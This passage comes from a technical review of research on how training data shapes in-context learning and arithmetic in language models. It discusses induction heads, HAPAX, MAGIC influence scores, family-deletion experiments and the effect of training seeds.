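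On the whole-sentence tasks, however, accuracy fell. For judging sentiment, which is close to the film-review example, it dropped from 64.6% to 17.4%. In such prompts, each label usually follows the same marker, so the right label repeats a pair of tokens from an earlier example. These are exactly the positions that HAPAX ignores in training. At every position that did count, repeating an earlier pair was wrong, so the model missed out on practice at copying and could also learn to avoid repetition.

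The larger HAPAX model seems to have learned to avoid labels it has just seen. Its accuracy on sentiment was 28.8% in the standard test and 86.7% when the examples left out the right label. Since there are only two labels, avoiding the one in the examples usually gives the right answer in the second version. That version therefore favours HAPAX, while the standard test puts it at a disadvantage. Word forms and translation give the fairest comparison, because leaving out the right answer made almost no difference there.

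A stricter variant of HAPAX also ignored near-repetitions, such as the same word with and without a space before it. This excluded 52.5% of the tokens and lowered the average on the standard test to 10.9%, although translation improved to 7.9%. No control masked this many tokens at random, so the drop could come from weaker copying or from the model having less to learn from.

The experiment also casts doubt on the loss-based in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues used. The HAPAX model got worse on this score during training, even as it learned few-shot tasks. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only from tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement. The score therefore seems to measure mostly copying in ordinary text. Chen, Luo and Pan used this score in their Pythia retraining, so the improvement they found may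 not extend to tasks such as forming the past tense.

### Adding practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, made the opposite change by mixing short snippets into ordinary training text. Each snippet was 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. Other versions reversed the second half, or alternated at random between repeated and reversed snippets. The chance of inserting a snippet before each natural text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero.

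They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights, with three seeds for each version. All versions of a given size trained for the same number of steps, so the snippets replaced some of the natural text.

At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number. But at 1 billion weights, the model trained only on natural text had 12 heads with positive induction scores, while the best model trained with snippets had 6. This result doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that the snippets reliably increase induction-head activity.

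Few-shot performance did not consistently improve at any size. On 14 standard benchmarks, the largest models averaged 24.2% with natural text and at most 24.3% with snippets. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the versions scored similarly at the smaller sizes, but natural text was clearly best at 1 billion weights. Natural text also gave lower perplexity at every size, so the snippet models may have done worse partly because they had seen less natural text.

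To find out how much the models relied on their induction heads, Sabry and Belz switched off the head with the highest induction score in each layer. For comparison, they switched off one random head per layer. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks, relative to the intact model.

| Model (weights) | Natural text: induction heads off | Natural text: random heads off | Forward snippets: induction heads off | Forward snippets: random heads off |
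|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Switching off induction heads did more damage than switching off random ones in every version, including those with reversed and mixed snippets. Sabry and Belz also conclude that models trained on natural text depend more heavily on a few such heads, while training on snippets creates several that can replace each other. The random controls make this less certain. In the 500-million-weight models, the gap between the two kinds of removal is larger for forward snippets (14.1 points) than for natural text (10.4 points), whereas their conclusion implies the opposite. The smallest models' results also seem very noisy, since switching off random heads produced a gain of 17%.

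The finding that more copying practice doesn't necessarily improve few-shot learning holds even if this interpretation is wrong. It means that a document's effect on an induction head is a poor proxy for its effect on few-shot tasks.

Other heads may matter more for those tasks. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. In all three models tested, disabling function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, but disabling induction heads had a larger effect on the loss-based score. Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads also developed under HAPAX.

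Small models may hardly learn from the examples. When Sabry and Belz shuffled the answers among the examples, accuracy fell in the two larger models but not in the one with 130 million weights. The small model apparently used the examples to recognise the format, not to learn which answer goes with which question. Since the largest retrained Pythia model had 160 million weights, a few-shot test of the retrained models might not have shown much either.

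### Copied and composed answers in OLMo-2

On most few-shot tests, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model copied from a similar example or worked the answer out. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which copying gives a different answer from working it out. In one invented language, "small" adds the ending -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt shows each ending separately, then three of the four combinations, including "zud-or-um" for "big one". It then asks for the "big many" form of "wug".

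Combining the endings gives "wug-or-nak". Copying them from the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Each prompt has new words and endings, so a model can't rely on a fixed vocabulary. Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied answer) / [p(copied answer) + p(correct answer)].

Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.7, and five of those were Pythia models. Eight had a P(copy) of at most 0.3. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the first group includes the Pythia model with 12 billion weights and the second includes the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion.

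OLMo-2 7B changed from one kind of answer to the other during training. To see what controlled its answers, the researchers blocked its attention to one part of the prompt at a time. At early checkpoints, hiding the ending of the closest example had the largest effect. Later, hiding the requested word ("many" in the example above) mattered more. The table shows roughly how many tokens the model had been trained on when each change occurred.

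| Behaviour of OLMo-2 7B | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word in over 85% of its answers | 11 billion |
| Gets the first ending right 70% of the time when asked for it alone | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations shown in the prompt correctly half the time | 224 billion |
| Gets the second ending right 70% of the time when asked for it alone | 338 billion |
| Depends more on the requested word than on the closest example | 336 to 630 billion |
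| Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance (25%) | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination correctly 15% of the time | 3.6 trillion |

On a new set of prompts, the switch again occurred between 336 and 630 billion tokens, but the rise in accuracy came at 1.8 trillion instead. At 630 billion, the requested word already had the larger effect, but accuracy was still below chance. Attribution based only on whether answers are right or wrong would therefore give no credit to the text that caused the switch.

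The timing also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When Yang and colleagues used short codes instead of word endings, accuracy rose above chance after about 143 billion tokens, ten times earlier and at about the same time as the requested word took over. The checkpoints therefore don't identify a single point in training when OLMo-2 learned to combine rules from its prompt.

The researchers followed 17 series of checkpoints, seven of which ended above chance. The requested word generally took over before or around the time accuracy rose, but an older OLMo model switched back and forth. Training on more text was not enough by itself, since OLMoE, another Ai2 model, never passed chance in 5 trillion tokens.

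### Training on definitions

The checkpoints show when the behaviour appeared but not which text caused it. To study the cause, Yang and colleagues took a partly trained SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion weights and trained it on another billion tokens. In one version, they replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents. Each document contained rules for the word endings of a small invented language, followed by questions about certain forms and their answers. In another version, they replaced the same share with real passages that define a term and later use it. A control model continued training on ordinary text.

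With the synthetic documents, P(copy) fell to 0.006 and the model wrote the correct form 99.4% of the time. With ordinary text or the real passages, P(copy) stayed near 0.84 and the model wrote the correct form only 1.3% of the time. Choosing passages with rarer terms, or adding a dictionary entry to them, made no difference. After 50 million tokens, of which only about 1.5 million were synthetic, the model was already correct 56% of the time.

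The researchers ran further controls on a 360-million-weight model, with two runs for each version. They tested whether the synthetic documents worked because each one required combinations that had not already appeared in it. Documents in which every required combination had already appeared, on a different word, worked almost as well. The two models trained on these documents wrote the correct form 65% and 77% of the time, compared with 71% and 84% for the two trained on the original synthetic documents.

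Another version penalised ten attention heads that favoured the copied answer. Their attention to the copied ending nearly disappeared, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Practice with the right kind of question produced the ability to combine endings, but suppressing copying did not.

These results show that a small amount of text can create the behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about where OLMo-2 got it. The synthetic documents have the same format as the test, though with different words and endings, and changed accuracy on five other tasks by at most three percentage points. The failure of the real passages is also weak evidence against them, because the model saw only about 30 million tokens of them, whereas OLMo-2's accuracy rose only after more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Nobody has yet retrained OLMo-2 with such passages removed from its corpus.

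Yang and colleagues also had a language model turn real documents into exercises that give labels new meanings, followed by a question about those meanings. They fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-weight model on these exercises and tested it on sorting texts into classes with made-up names, much like calling good reviews "apple" and bad ones "stone". Its accuracy on three datasets was 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 percentage points higher than after fine-tuning on the original documents. Performance on the word-ending test did not change. The model fine-tuned on the synthetic documents had nearly solved that test, but it was slightly less accurate on two tests that swapped the meanings of familiar labels. Each kind of text therefore improved only one of the two ways of using a prompt.

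### What remains of the link to induction heads

Olsson and colleagues suggested that models gain a wide range of in-context abilities when induction heads suddenly form. HAPAX is good evidence against this as a general account, since the model learned several kinds of few-shot task without that sudden change.

Induction heads may still play a smaller role. HAPAX weakened copying without eliminating it, so some few-shot tasks may need a little copying. Picking an item out of a list depends on copying much more directly, and the HAPAX model did far worse at it. With three items, it chose the first one correctly 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. Even the word-ending test requires the model to repeat a new word before adding the endings, and OLMo-2 learned to repeat the word long before it could combine the endings.

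### The same document with different scores

The same change to the training data can improve accuracy on one task and reduce it on another. Removing the training signal from repeated pairs lowered accuracy on sentiment by 47 percentage points and raised it on past tenses by 23. Averaged over all 34 tasks, accuracy fell by 1.1 points when the right answer could appear among the examples and rose by 7.0 when it could not.

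Influence scores have the same problem. The formula is linear in the gradient of the test loss, so a document's score for a mixed set of prompts is the weighted average of its scores for the separate tasks. Suppose a settings file full of repeated strings scores 3 for sentiment and −1 for past tenses. If half of the prompts test each task, its overall score is 1, and the file appears to help few-shot learning. If nine in ten prompts test past tenses, the same file and model give a score of −0.6, and the file appears to hurt few-shot learning.

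This also affects the interpretation of the study of parallel structures, which averaged few-shot accuracy over nine tasks, including copying. A different set of tasks could have given a larger or smaller effect for the same text. Researchers could instead score documents for each task separately and check how well the rankings agree, as Ruis and colleagues did for reasoning questions. If the rankings for sentiment, past tenses and made-up labels had little in common, a single list of documents responsible for few-shot learning would mostly reflect which tasks were chosen.

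## Arithmetic learned from scratch: scores, seeds and stages

Few-shot learning combines many tasks, and nobody knows in advance which texts teach it. Arithmetic is easier to study, because researchers can write all the arithmetic in the training text themselves and hold back one kind of problem for the test. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) did this with small language models and scored the training text with MAGIC, a method that follows each text's effect through the training run. Over short stretches of training, the scores predicted the effect of removing text very well. But the rankings of individual texts from different runs had almost nothing in common.

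### Following a text through the training run

The usual influence function starts from a finished model and assumes that training has reached a minimum. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this assumption by differentiating through training. It multiplies each training example's loss by a weight, which is normally 1; setting the weight to 0 removes the example. With the initial model and the data order held fixed, the final test loss depends only on these weights. An example's score is the derivative of that loss with respect to the example's weight, so a positive score means that the example raised the test loss. The predicted change in test loss from removing a set of examples is minus the sum of their scores.

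MAGIC finds the slopes by going through training backwards. Let sₜ be the state at step t, which includes the model's weights and any running averages that the optimiser keeps, and let hₜ be the update that produces the next state. The calculation starts with Δ_T, the slope of the test loss with respect to the final state. At each earlier step, the chain rule gives

βₜ = (∂hₜ/∂w)ᵀ Δₜ₊₁ and Δₜ = (∂hₜ/∂sₜ)ᵀ Δₜ₊₁.

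Here βₜ is the effect of the examples in step t through that step, and Δₜ carries the sensitivity back to the previous step. Summing βₜ over all steps gives the scores.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards a target. Document A has the target 4 and document B has the target 6. Training on A and then B moves the weight to 2 and then to 4. Each step added 2, but B's step also halved A's contribution to 1. The scores for the final weight are therefore 1 for A and 2 for B, and deleting either document lowers the final weight by its score. Deleting both lowers it by 4, rather than by 3, the sum of the scores, because the documents interact. In the opposite order, the scores would be 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B.

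MAGIC is thus exact only to first order and for a single run. In tests that removed a random 1% of the training data, its LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google language model that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned. Earlier methods scored 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC's scores became less accurate as the share removed grew towards 20%, where a linear approximation fits less well.

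MAGIC succeeds partly because it predicts how one particular run would have gone with the same seed and different data, so seed noise doesn't affect the comparison. Most methods instead predict how models would behave on average over seeds. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds would estimate the same thing, but each test question needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) treats the scores for all test questions as one matrix, and recovering that matrix would cover every question at once.

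The method also requires smooth training, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the texts used in those steps then get no scores.

### Four kinds of arithmetic text

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights on an even mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families, and the table shows the problem "start with 17, multiply by 2, then add 6" as it appears in each.

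| Family | Text |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | The problem in a fixed format, a "WORK" marker, then 34 and 40 as labelled steps |
| Verbal procedures | "Multiply by 2 to get 34. Add 6 to get 40." |
| Code traces | x = x * 2, with the comment x = 34, and so on |
| Primitive facts | 88 * 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418 |

Primitive facts use the same operations on unrelated numbers, so they never show one result being used to compute the next. Each family had the same number of tokens, and problems recurred equally often across families.

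The training problems combined two operations in five different orders, but never addition followed by multiplication. The researchers reserved that order for the 200 test problems, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The main model, which had 152 million weights and trained on 3 billion tokens, solved all 200 a third of the way through training. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them.

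This fits the definition of an emergent ability, since nobody trained the model on that order, but the ability is narrow. The arithmetic models solved up to 99% of simpler problems written in symbols or in the wording of the verbal procedures, but at most 2% of the same problems written in ordinary English. They also failed almost completely when the number to add or subtract had three digits, because in the training text it had at most two.

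### Full runs and short windows

The 86-million-weight model trained for 30,518 steps. As MAGIC went back through them, the size of Δ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.5% per step, it would grow about 150-fold in 1,000 steps and about 10⁶⁶-fold over the whole run. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold numbers only up to about 3 × 10³⁸, and 44.7% of the text blocks ended up without a finite score.

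More precise arithmetic would probably not have helped. The largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰, which would mean that removing one block changes the test loss by that amount. The score may be mathematically correct as a slope, but it applies only to changes in the block's weight far smaller than deleting the block.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues also limited the size of Δ at each step, which made every score finite without changing the model. These scores had an LDS of 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each test used only 12 removed subsets, so a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.7. That range is wide, but it excludes near-perfect predictions like those Ilyas and Engstrom reported. Stronger damping in the optimiser made training smoother but stopped the model from learning arithmetic.

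The researchers then switched to scoring short windows of training. For each window, they started from a saved checkpoint of the main model and trained it for 100 more steps on 25,600 new blocks of 512 tokens. They removed a random 1% of the blocks, retrained from the same checkpoint, and repeated this 48 times.

| Window starts at step | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range over eight problems |
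|---|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.86 | 0.78–0.96 |
| 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These results are very good, although the effects were small. In the first window, removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the test loss by 0.08%. The scores were least accurate in the window that began when the model had just started to solve problems.

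The windows also used larger batches than the original run, 512 blocks per step instead of 64, so they are not excerpts from it. In the smaller model, windows with 64 blocks per step had an LDS of 0.08. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Smaller batches also meant more steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether batch size or the number of steps caused the low LDS values. The accurate scores are for short continuations under favourable settings, each covering less than half a percent of the blocks in the full run.

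For comparison, the researchers scored the same blocks by the gradient dot product at the window's first checkpoint. This score plausibly ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, but its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21. A plausible list of influential texts is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right. The search for supportive texts in OPT's corpus used a closely related score, but the researchers there checked their selection by training on it.

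### Why the error grows

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of related methods, suggests why short windows work better. The researchers left one example out of one training step, kept the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the result with the predicted effect. They found two main sources of error.

One is the optimiser. Most language models train with AdamW, which scales each weight's update using running averages of past gradients, so leaving out an example also changes the size of later updates. Earlier formulas assume plain gradient descent, which keeps no such averages. The table gives Spearman correlations with the true effects for a formula that accounts for AdamW and one that assumes plain gradient descent.

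| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

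The other source of error is the straight-line approximation. Its error rises with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the example. On MNIST, the AdamW formula ranked examples within the same step almost perfectly at every learning rate tested when that step was very near the end of training.

Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, which follows the real optimiser and so avoids the first error. But it uses the same straight-line approximation, so the second error probably affects it too. This is a problem for tracing abilities because many first appear early in training, when learning rates are usually highest, and texts seen then are followed by the most training steps.

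### Rankings of blocks and patterns in families

A score that predicts the results of retraining very well within one run can still be a poor guide to another run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues compared four windows that used identical blocks but differed in batch size, optimiser or damping. The Spearman correlations between the windows' block rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as random lists would. Karthikeyan and Søgaard had found similar instability in small image classifiers.

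Even within one window, rankings for different test problems correlated at only 0.08 to 0.42. All eight problems used the same two operations in the same order and format, so one would expect them to depend on mostly the same texts.

The families behaved more consistently. The researchers measured how often each family appeared among the most helpful and most harmful 5% of blocks, relative to its share of the corpus. Worked examples and primitive facts were overrepresented in both groups, while web text was rare in both until the model had nearly mastered the problems. This pattern recurred across seeds, batch sizes, optimisers and both model sizes.

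The pattern shows which families have large effects, but not whether those effects are helpful. Each family's average score was close to zero and changed sign between windows. An arithmetic block probably changes the weights that the model uses for arithmetic, and whether the change helps on a particular problem depends on the current state of those weights. Testing whether a family helps overall requires removing it from the training data.

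### Deleting a whole family

The deletion experiment started from step 2,114, when the model solved 17 problems. Each version removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks and trained the model on the rest for eight epochs, with three seeds. The first two numeric columns give each family's share of the extreme 5% in the window from the same checkpoint, divided by its share of the corpus, so 1 means the two shares are equal.

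| Removed | Among most helpful | Among most harmful | Problems solved (three seeds) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 119, 126, 133 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 137, 139, 141 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 142, 143, 146 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 161, 163, 165 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 143, 146, 155 | 148 |

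Without worked examples, the model could no longer solve even the few problems it had solved before. The effect is far too large to be chance, but it is harder to interpret, because worked examples are the only family in the same format as the test. The model may have lost the ability to combine operations, or only the habit of writing out answers in that format. Testing the retrained model on the same problems in the verbal format would help show which it lost.

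Primitive facts are a cleaner case because they share neither the test's format nor its chaining of operations. Deleting any arithmetic family lowered arithmetic's share of the text to 43%, while random deletion left it at 50%, so it is fairer to compare primitive facts with the other arithmetic families. The loss is still 13 to 18 problems in that comparison. Deleting web text raised arithmetic's share to 57%, which could explain the gain in the fifth row.

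The four arithmetic families rank in the same order in the deletion results and the window scores. Two unrelated rankings of four families would match one time in 24, and the difference between code traces and verbal procedures is within the noise. Most window settings also used a single seed.

Texts from before a window can also matter. The researchers pretrained one 86-million-weight model on code and another on web text, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model pretrained on code solved 130 test problems and the other solved 26, although neither had seen arithmetic before. Scores from the arithmetic phase can't measure the code's effect, because they cover only the blocks in that phase. In later continuations from both models, with random blocks removed, the gap was smaller, at 161 problems against 130, so part of the original difference may be due to timing.

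### When help turns into harm

A text's effect also depends on when it appears in training. Lee, Smith and colleagues, whose toy network learned about animals and plants, explain this with a different definition of influence. They calculate the covariance between the loss on a training text and the loss on a test text across many sets of weights close to the current ones. If the two losses rise and fall together, training on one text should help with the other.

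When a model is changing from one solution to another, the covariance includes an extra term,

p(1 − p) × (difference in loss on the training text) × (difference in loss on the test text),

where p is the probability of the old solution and each difference is between the two solutions. If the new solution lowers the losses by 2 and 3, the term is 0.54 at p = 0.9 and peaks at 1.5 when p is one half. If it lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative. A text's influence can therefore peak, or change sign, while an ability is forming.

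In Pythia, opening and closing brackets and similar marks behaved this way. Very early on, training on one kind helped the model predict the other, but the effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. In a separate experiment on a small language model, giving repeated patterns more weight made induction heads form faster, and this worked much better when done as the heads were starting to form than when done earlier.

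A score summed over the whole run can hide such changes. If a page appears twice and lowers the test loss by 5 units the first time but raises it by 5 the second, its total is zero. That is the right score for someone who wants to delete both copies, but the page still changed the loss each time it appeared. If a page appears only once, its score depends on where shuffling put it in the data order.

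### The same corpus with ten seeds

Whether an ability appears at all can depend on the seed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten seeds for each size. In one test, the prompt gives a sequence that ends in 9, then repeats it and stops just before the 9. They counted the ability as present once 9 was the model's most likely next token.

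With 160 million or more weights, all ten models learned this by the end of training, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size but with different seeds learned it at widely different steps, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token also jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so the suddenness doesn't come only from the all-or-nothing criterion. However, most checkpoints were roughly 2 billion tokens apart, so a gradual change between them would also look sudden.

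Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint without the ability to the first one with it. They copied the attention pattern of one head from the later model into the earlier one, measured how much the probability of the right answer rose, and repeated this for every head. Copying the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together recovered most of the jump. The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed except the right attention patterns. This locates the change inside the model, but it doesn't identify the texts from which the model learned those patterns.

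The authors attribute the variation to the models' initial weights. But van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who trained 45 of these 50 models, explain in *PolyPythias* that each new seed also changed how the software shuffled and packed documents into training sequences. Every model trained on the same corpus, but comparing seeds can't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order.

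*PolyPythias* reports that training is largely stable, but this is compatible with the claim of randomness, because overall performance can be predictable even when success on a particular prompt is not. Average scores on standard tests were similar across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs, both at 410 million weights, stood out as failures. Individual answers varied much more. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's κ, was about 0.5 at the end of training, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a four-option test with a 25% chance of agreement, two models would then choose the same option about 63% of the time.

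An average score can also be far from the score of any model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained several models of each size on addition and tested them on longer problems. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. If half the runs score 10% and half score 90%, the mean is 50%, although no run scores near it. The study also found that the choice of seed determines whether a chart of performance against size shows a sudden jump or a smooth rise.

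If an ability appears in seven out of ten training runs on the same corpus, a missing document can't explain why it didn't appear in the other three. But including a class of texts can change the probability that the ability appears. Suppose it raises this probability from 40% to 80%. An experiment would need about 20 runs with the class and 20 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Only ten seeds exist for each Pythia model.

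### What one document's contribution can mean

If removing a page raises the test loss by 3 units in one training run but lowers it by 2 in a second and by 0.7 in a third, all three figures can be correct. For a released model, the relevant figure comes from its own run, but MAGIC can't yet estimate that figure reliably for a full pretraining run.

Someone choosing data for the next model needs the average, which here is a rise of only 0.1. Averaging scores over enough runs might reveal a stable ranking. If scores from two runs correlate at 0.05, about 5% of their variance comes from something the runs share. By a standard formula for the reliability of averages, an average over about 76 runs would then correlate at 0.8 with an average over another 76. If the true correlation is zero, no number of runs would be enough, and the measured values don't rule that out.

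Averaging a page's score over seeds usually also averages over data orders, and so over when the model sees the page. A page that reliably helps early in training and harms later could then score near zero, even though placing it early would always help. Its contribution is better described as an effect at a particular stage of training, which researchers could test by inserting the page at the same stage in every run.

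Measuring the effect of a large family of documents takes far fewer runs. In the deletion experiment, removing the worked examples reduced the number of problems solved by 148, about 24 times the standard deviation between the three runs with random deletions.
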